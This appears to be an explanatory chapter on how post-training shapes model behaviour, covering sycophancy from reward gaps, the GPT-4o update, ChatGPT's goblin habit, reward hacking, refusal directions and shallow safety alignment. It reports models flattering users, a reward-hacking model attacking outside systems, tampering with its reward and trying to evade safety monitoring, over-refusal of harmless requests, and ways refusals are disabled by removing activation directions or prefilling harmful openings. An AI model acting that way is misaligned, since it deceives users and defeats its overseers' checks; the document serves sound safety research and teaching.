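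As the theory predicted, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is a fairly easy test, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the responses, but it does show that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. An RLHF-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, but this single comparison can't show that reward gaps were the cause.

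Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the best available at the time. They tested each model only on questions it got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored that answer above the correct one in 24 to 63% of cases. The oldest model did worst, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.

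### Penalising agreement

If the reward favours agreement with false claims, one remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with one. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the running example, λ is 0.5 for every β. Agreement and correction then earn the same reward, so the rate of agreement stays at the starting model's 30%. Among all models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

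This result is theoretical, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The method needs an agreement detector and a way to know that the user's claim is false. A model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a claim through selective framing.

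Penalising all agreement would be easier, but it would also discourage a model from agreeing with users who are right. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove a direction for user agreement from the reward models' activations, they could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

### Where real training departs from the formula

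Real training only approximates the exponential solution. The solution assumes that the probability of each response can change independently, but all of a model's responses depend on the same weights. Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and can be badly wrong about unusual responses, which strong optimisation tends to find. Training also stops after a set amount of computation, whether or not it has reached the optimum.

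The effective tilt strength can be hard to determine because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different habits. Some developers also leave out the penalty for change. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, which rewards verifiably correct answers, has no KL penalty. Without a penalty, a perfectly optimised model would give only the highest-reward response to each prompt, but real training stops well short of that.

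The formula is therefore more useful for predicting which way a behaviour will move than for predicting how far.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product came from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company saw the problem clearly, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

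OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

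This account fits the theory well. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, the total gap is the same weighted sum of their gaps. Suppose the primary signal scores correction 0.5 higher than agreement, while thumbs ratings score agreement 1.0 higher than correction (the figures are invented). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total reward is 0.35 higher for correction. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.10 higher for agreement. At β = 4, a model that starts at 30% agreement would fall to 10% in the first case and rise to 39% in the second, although neither signal has changed.

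The theory also helps explain why testing failed. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and its other automated tests looked good. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but their approval could easily have had the same bias as the thumbs ratings. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

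However, OpenAI published no reward gaps, weights or results from training runs that left out one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Memory, which OpenAI thought made sycophancy worse in some cases, affects the context as well as any training that uses it. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison of several changes made at once, plus OpenAI's own explanation of the cause, which it called an early assessment.

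An experiment with a similar signal makes the role of user feedback more plausible. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users would give a response a "Love" reaction. Across ten past model updates, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of users' actual "Love" reactions. The paper warns that this reward model, used alone, would put too much weight on a positive tone, and recommends combining it with checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety.

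### Length and formatting

Preference training can reward the form of a response in the same way. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models trained on preferences often favour long responses, lists and jargon even when these add nothing. Long answers tend to be more thorough, and lists may be more common in the responses raters choose, so a reward model can learn to reward length or lists in themselves.

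Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems to separate length from quality. They compared how often each of five reward models preferred a correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer was concise (171 words on average) and when it was padded (477 words). The oldest model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did worse when it was padded, because they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. One of these newer models still tended to give higher rewards to longer responses on a general test, so a simple correlation between length and reward would have suggested a bias towards length rather than against it.

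Correcting one bias can create another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights by reinforcement learning, with or without a penalty on response length, and ran each setting four times. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes.

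A likely reason is that phrases expressing doubt make responses longer, and reward models tend to score them lower anyway. In tests by Fein and colleagues, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A penalty on agreement could also have side effects, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot rule them out. To check for them, developers have to train or select with the corrected reward and then measure several other traits in the resulting responses.

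### Loss of variety

The exponential solution also predicts that responses will become more alike. Suppose a model is equally likely to open a story in any of ten ways, and one opening earns 0.5 more reward than the others. At β = 4, that opening's share rises from 10% to 45%. Responses with equal rewards would keep their relative probabilities, so the loss of variety comes from differences in reward, including differences that may reflect little more than raters' taste.

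Preference training is not always the main cause of lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 through its training stages. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much variety each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
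|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

SFT removed the most variety in both versions. The Think model's SFT examples came from only two other models, which may explain its larger loss. DPO reduced variety substantially in Instruct but only a little in Think, perhaps because Think had little variety left. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, since the Instruct model's SFT began from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average, even without a KL penalty.

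Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, where variety is valuable in itself, an AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but variety fell by 63%.

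## Why do rewarded habits spread beyond the setting that rewarded them?

Because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in others where nobody rewarded it. The habit is more likely to stay in its original setting if training also pushes the model to distinguish that setting from others. A harmless verbal tic in ChatGPT and a tendency to cheat on tasks, both from 2026, illustrate this.

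### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, when complaints about an overfamiliar tone led it to check for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. That didn't seem alarming, but with GPT-5.4 the company and its users noticed a bigger increase.

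A second analysis found that much of the creature language appeared in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses.

The system prompt explained part of this, but goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training also played a part. One reward used in reinforcement learning encouraged the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score the outputs that contained either word higher.

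The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, which does not by itself explain why goblins also appeared in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

The habit could have grown by the same proportion everywhere and still produced the lopsided totals. Suppose, using invented figures, that goblins appear in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy responses and 1 of every 10,000 others. If training triples both rates, they become 234 and 3, and Nerdy's share of all mentions stays the same. The habit would still look like a quirk of one personality, even though it had spread everywhere.

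OpenAI measured the word counts, the difference in reward and the parallel rise in the two settings, and inferred that the Nerdy reward caused the rise and that the habit spread from there. Outputs with goblins may have scored well because they were more playful in other ways, though training would still have reinforced the goblins along with the playfulness. A more serious problem is that some other reward or data source could have encouraged creature language in both settings. To rule this out, OpenAI could train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare their ordinary conversations. It reports no such experiment, so the evidence for the spread is detailed but correlational.

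### When a model's outputs become training data

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so goblins become more common in the samples the model writes during reinforcement learning. Developers then reuse some of these samples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the model more likely to write about goblins.

A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This increase is consistent with the feedback loop, but it does not show how much the reused samples contributed.

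A habit needs selection to grow, since copying alone should leave it equally common. If a model uses a word in 0.1% of its responses and its successor perfectly imitates a random sample of them, the successor will also use the word 0.1% of the time. But if responses with the word are 1.5 times as likely to be kept for training as those without it, the odds of using it multiply by 1.5 each round, and after five rounds it appears in about 0.76% of responses.

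In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs. With supervised finetuning (SFT) on chat responses, the traits mostly faded or stayed constant. When base models learned from free-form documents instead, they found amplification, defined as a lasting rise of 15 points on a scale of 1 to 100, in only 12 of 270 trials.

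The exception was DPO, which reliably amplified traits when each round continued from the previous checkpoint and trained the model to prefer that checkpoint's outputs to the original model's. The amplification almost vanished when each round restarted from the original model. Continual SFT did not produce it, so it depended on both the preference training and the changes accumulated across rounds.

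If the same holds for the goblin habit, SFT probably carried it from one model to the next, while rewards strengthened it. However, the experiments used extreme starting traits and trained only on text written by models, whereas commercial developers mix and select their data more carefully. Strong amplification also tended to damage the models. One ended up writing only strings of clover and sparkle emojis. A developer would be unlikely to miss that, but could much more easily overlook a few extra mentions of goblins.

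### Three remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data containing them. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt in Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

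Removing the reward stops training from reinforcing the habit, and filtering the data interrupts the feedback loop. The instruction changes only the context and leaves the habit in the weights. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins back. The company reports no test that separates the effects of the three remedies.

Other experiments give some reason to doubt the filtering. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied which model had written the answers. The model trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro often doubted that the year was 2026, a habit of Gemini models. The habit largely disappeared when researchers used the original Olmo answers instead.

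The researchers then identified the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect on the habit, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's removed it. If the prompts are only dropped, the model can still learn the habit from Gemini's other answers, because it has no examples of what to do instead.

Rosser and Lee had similar trouble in a scaled-down version of Olmo 3's SFT. They removed the bold markers from all the training data, but the resulting model used bold text just as often. They suspect that mid-training had already taught Olmo these habits as part of an assistant persona, which almost any SFT brings out. Filtering did work in a test where half the examples came from a dataset of risky financial advice. When a language model picked out the examples to remove, the share of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to zero.

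Filtering therefore seems to work best when a habit comes from one identifiable source. A keyword filter can easily find answers that mention goblins, but it leaves in other playful answers by the same model, which may be enough to bring the habit back.

### What keeps a habit local

A simplified network shows why a reward for one personality could affect the others. Suppose the score (logit) for "goblin" is w·h, where h is the activation and w is a list of weights that training can change. Under the Nerdy prompt, h = s + n, where s is present in every conversation and n, which is perpendicular to s, appears only with that prompt. In ordinary conversation, h is just s. A training step that reinforces the word under the Nerdy prompt adds η(s + n) to w, where η is the step size, so the scores rise by

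$$\Delta_{\text{Nerdy}} = \eta\left(\lVert s \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2\right), \qquad \Delta_{\text{elsewhere}} = \eta \lVert s \rVert^2$$

If n accounts for a tenth of the squared length of h, the score rises 90% as much elsewhere as under the Nerdy prompt. For a rare word, equal rises in score produce nearly equal proportional rises in frequency. This model therefore predicts parallel curves like OpenAI's when n is small, although OpenAI published no measurements from inside the network.

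Adding an equally strong training step that discourages goblins in ordinary conversation subtracts ηs from w and leaves only ηn. The score still rises by η‖n‖² under the Nerdy prompt but no longer changes elsewhere. The Nerdy reward included no such step because it applied only to Nerdy responses.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of contrasting examples in SFT. The data for Tülu 3, an open model, includes about 250 questions with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and answers that correct the premise. Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises in the same format too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained further models with fewer false-premise questions or more true-premise ones, the unwanted denials became less common, and every model still rejected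 more than 90% of the false premises.

A model may also use the wrong cue to tell settings apart. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody requested. Rewards can cause the same confusion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

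A model can learn to misbehave selectively when rewards differ between settings and it can see cues that tell the settings apart. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models by reinforcement learning to satisfy simulated users. Half the users rewarded answers that served their short-term wishes, even harmful ones, and the prompts contained signs of which kind of user was asking. One trained model said "Go for it!" to an approval-seeking user who was considering smoking to stay thin, but gave a more cautious user healthy ways to manage stress.

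Another way to keep a habit local is to confine it to particular weights. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, used a monitor to detect cheating during reinforcement learning. They directed what the model learned from the detected cases into a separate set of weights, which they deleted after training. In small models this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the task. Detected and undetected cheating therefore seem to depend partly on the same weights.

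### When the rewarded habit is cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answers to a test. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied its wider effects in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Anthropic model on 80 of the company's production environments in which they knew it could cheat. They think the result plausibly shows what a real training run might produce if the company made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

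The model, called Hacker-Opus, went on to do far worse than cheat on an exercise. In simulated security tests, it attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to please the grader or get a high score.

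The starting checkpoint, which had not learned to reward hack, never made unauthorised attacks, which is good evidence that the additional training caused the later attacks. A copy trained for equally long on environments without loopholes would be a better control, because it would separate the effect of reward hacking from the effect of further reinforcement learning.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. The habit had spread to new kinds of task and much more serious actions, but it still depended on having something to score well on, so safety tests without a grader would miss it.

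Eshuijs and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments that suggest when safety training helps. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on easily discovered hacks, and the models went on to more severe ones, such as tampering with their rewards. Standard safety training did not prevent this. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking in production environments led to misbehaviour in safety tests and realistic agent tasks. Their successful remedies included more diverse safety training and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour.

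The difference makes sense if habits spread through shared weights. If all the safety examples come from one kind of conversation, the model can learn to behave well there and still cheat elsewhere. More varied examples make it harder for the model to keep the two settings separate. Inoculation prompting may also work partly by separating contexts. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines whether some of its benefit comes from the model tying the habit to the presence of any added prompt, even an irrelevant one.

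### Predicting which habits will spread

Researchers can often explain why a habit spread, but they can't yet reliably predict whether one will. In the simplified network, the spread depends on how much the activations in two settings overlap. A developer would have to measure this overlap separately for each habit, and it can change during training.

Model size does not reliably predict how much more harmfully a model treats users who reward harmful answers than other users. Eshuijs and colleagues found that this gap shrank with model size when the model played a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84) but grew when it played a general assistant giving advice (+0.81). They traced the reversal to details such as the assigned role and how openly the prompt revealed the type of user.

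Most safety benchmarks did not predict the gap either. Scores for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety training, were almost unrelated to the gap in the life-coach and general-advice settings. Sycophancy scores did predict it in the general-advice setting, where the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear. The models had at most 14 billion weights, and language models simulated the users, so these correlations may not hold for commercial products.

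Results also differ between model families. Højmark and colleagues developed a test of whether reinforcement learning makes models care about pleasing the grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to replicate their effect in Olmo 3. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and SFT, and cautions against assuming the same of other models.

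Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Better measurements of this kind could have drawn attention to the Nerdy reward earlier. Predicting the trait's spread would also require knowing where it will appear after training, including in settings nobody thought to test. After cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged in an assessment that its pre-release audits had not warned it of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

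## How does safety training produce refusals?

Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests. They usually begin by writing a policy on what the model should decline, then adjust the model's weights in post-training so that it follows the policy. In the open models that researchers have examined, refusals of harmful requests depend on something close to a single switch in the activations. This switch is partly separate from how the model represents whether a request is harmful, which helps to explain why models refuse some harmless requests and why later training can weaken refusals.

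### From a written policy to a training signal

Training needs examples or scores, so developers have to convert the policy into one or the other. The simplest method trains the model on the judgements of people who have read the policy, without including the policy itself in the training data. These people write suitable refusals to harmful requests and mix them with helpful answers to ordinary requests for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Raters can then apply the same policy when they compare pairs of responses for preference training.

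In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model makes most of the judgements about harmfulness. In the first stage, the model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer against a principle from a written list, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each request, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers use these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. In the original version, they still used human ratings to train for helpfulness.

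OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) teaches a reasoning model the content of the safety policy. A model first receives the relevant part of the policy with each request and reasons about how it applies before answering. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the reasoning and answers, and developers keep the good ones. They then remove the policy from the prompts and use the remaining examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the model has to learn to recall the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a grader with access to the policy scores new answers.

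Character training applies similar methods to a model's personality and values. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* quotes Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, on how it works. In the process she describes, researchers write descriptions of the traits they want. The model generates user messages relevant to a trait, writes several responses to each, and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Training then favours the higher-ranked responses. Character can change how a model refuses without changing whether it does. When researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B several different personalities, every version declined to help a user buy steroids, but each refused in its own style.

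Developers now publish some of the documents behind this training, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which explains the reasons for its principles. Askell has confirmed that Anthropic uses its constitution in supervised learning, and Lambert thinks it is probably used in other stages too. Lambert considers it a major unknown how much effort each company puts into making its models follow its document. Outsiders can therefore compare a model's behaviour with what its developer says it intended, but they can't tell which training step caused a mismatch.

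### A direction for refusal

The modern study of refusal inside the network began with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests, recorded the activations h at the template tokens just before the response, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmful request}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmless request})$$

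This is the same difference-in-means method that produces persona vectors. Arditi and colleagues calculated r at several positions and layers and kept the version with the strongest effect on refusals.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The experiments changed the models' activations along a single direction, r. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous. Removing the component along r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Together, these results are good evidence that refusal depends on this part of the activations and doesn't merely coincide with it.

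However, r mixes two differences between the sets of requests, because on a harmful request the model may both represent the request as harmful and prepare to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by taking a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the template tokens after it. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing whether the model represented the request as harmful.

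Whether a model refuses a request therefore doesn't always match whether it represents the request as harmful. According to *Minionese* (2026), which summarises this work, a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model may also refuse a request it represents as harmless. *HARC* (2026) proposes a form of fine-tuning that links the model's internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

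### One direction or many

Later work found that r is not the only direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for directions that make a model refuse harmless requests when added and that, when removed, stop it refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. Their search found whole cones of them. A cone consists of every combination

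$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of n perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ, apart from zero, and every direction in it controls refusal.

A simplified example shows how one direction can be enough to control refusal even when many such directions exist. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score w·h exceeds 0.6, where w is a unit vector, and a harmful request produces h = w, for a score of 1. Now consider two perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to w. Adding one unit of either raises the score by 0.71. Removing either from h lowers the score to 0.5, which is below the threshold. Either direction would look like "the" refusal direction in an experiment, although the two share only their overlap with w.

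Changing a network's activations along one direction can affect a perpendicular direction in later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions that stay unaffected when the others are removed. They found several, which suggests that more than one mechanism produces refusals.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of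 direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy, asking for clarification or deflecting. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, along with more specialised features that could account for these styles.

Removing the safety direction caused safety refusals to collapse, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the time for other reasons, such as when a request was incomplete or asked for something they could not do.

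*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that one direction was enough to reliably switch on and off the refusals that come from safety training, and that adding more brought little improvement. Different calculation methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, as the cone result would predict.

When models were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions could not reliably control their refusals of harmless questions. Removing these directions had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B and damaged the text in Qwen2.5 3B. Removing the safety direction also had little effect. These refusals may depend more on how the model follows instructions than on anything safety training added. The study tested only these two models, both of which are small.

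Having several refusal directions doesn't make refusals robust. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found in four models that blocking a single direction was enough to disable refusal. Six different types of jailbreak all reduced the activation of that direction, by up to 83%. Their remedy is to block the known refusal directions while training the model to refuse, so that it has to develop another, and then repeat. The resulting models gave harmful answers to 1.6% of jailbreak attempts on average, which supports the view that a shared point of failure made the original models vulnerable.

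### How the training method changes the circuit

The work described so far studied finished chat models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, instead trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion weights to refuse, using three methods. The first was ordinary SFT. The second was SFT on examples that reason about whether a request is safe before answering it, which resembles the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. The third was ORPO, a preference method similar to DPO that needs no copy of the starting model for comparison.

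The first two columns of the table give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered on two tests, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. The last column gives the percentage of harmless requests it refused on XSTest, a set of 250 prompts that look dangerous but aren't.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
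| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 65.5 | 55.5 | 6.0 |
| SFT | 34.3 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 21.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 72.1 | 59.1 | 0.4 |
| SFT | 31.0 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| SFT with reasoning | 7.9 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| ORPO | 0.0 | 3.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 33.3 | 51.2 | 17.2 |
| SFT | 7.4 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 4.3 | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 3.8 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

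The methods also produced different refusal directions. In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless activations peaked in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues then used activation patching to find which parts of the network most affect refusal. In Llama, the strongest component after plain SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal, while after SFT with reasoning it was a multi-layer perceptron that promoted refusal. In Qwen, multi-layer perceptrons had the strongest effect regardless of the training method. The same training can therefore produce different circuits in different base models.

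This controlled comparison is imperfect. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 they used in the other conditions, and some of its advantage may come from the data. The measurements are also noisy. When they ran one ORPO model twice with the same settings, the response to 7% of the harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

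### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a request that the policy allows. A typical test question is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Llama 3.1 8B refused 6% of such questions as a base model and 60% after plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so this training caused most of these refusals.

The usual explanation for why models refuse harmless requests is that they learn surface cues. Suppose 100 training requests contain the word "kill", and 95 of them are paired with refusals. A model that refuses whenever the word appears will match 95 examples, so the loss creates little pressure to learn a subtler rule. Tülu 3 denied true premises for the same reason after training on questions with false ones. The remedy in both cases is to add examples that contain the cue but should get a normal answer. Coalson and Hong added 200 XSTest prompts to their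 training data to stop the model from refusing everything that contained certain words.

If models over-refuse because they rely on surface cues, SFT with reasoning should help, because its examples connect the decision to a reason and not just to a word. It reduced over-refusal compared with plain SFT in all three models, and almost eliminated it in Gemma. But ORPO also reduced over-refusal in all three without any reasoning, so reliance on surface cues may not be the only cause, or comparing good and bad responses may also weaken that reliance.

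Over-refusal may arise partly after a model has judged whether a request is harmful, since a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. Nguyen and colleagues found some support for this in the ORPO version of Gemma. Steering it slightly away from refusal lowered over-refusal from 31% to 20%, with only a marginal rise in harmful answers. If the model had been unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, harmful answers should have risen by about as much as over-refusal fell.

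Stronger protection against jailbreaks often makes over-refusal worse. In tests by Coalson and Hong, the chat version of Llama 2 7B answered 72% of harmless XSTest prompts, and an earlier defence cut this to 30%. With their own method, models answered an average of 88.5% of harmless prompts across two tests, although training on XSTest prompts may have raised the score on one of them. These rates all come from small open models, so they are a poor guide to commercial assistants. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that safety-trained models over-refuse most in some of the tasks where over-refusal matters most, such as analysing malware and securing computer systems.

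### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Safety training need not change every part of a response equally. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models at each position k in a harmful answer y to a request x:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})\ \|\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})\big)$$

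"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, measuring how much their next-token predictions differed at each position in harmful answers. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later on, which suggests that the training had mostly changed how a response begins. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

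Starting a response with a refusal can be enough to make a model look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests, but to only 2% when its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned in pretraining that refusals in ordinary text are rarely followed by detailed instructions. Safety training can therefore succeed most easily by making such openings likely. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its responses to the test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

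The training data and rewards give the model little reason to learn anything beyond opening with a refusal. The refusal examples people write don't begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model nearly always opens with a refusal, so the reward rarely penalises what would follow a harmful opening.

If safety training mainly affects how a response opens, it can make a model look safer in tests than it is. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time but gives a harmful answer 90% of the time when it doesn't. A test would find harmful answers only 0.9% of the time, but the rate would rise to 90% if something prevented the opening refusal. When Qi and colleagues started chat models' responses with the beginning of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as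 that beginning grew longer.

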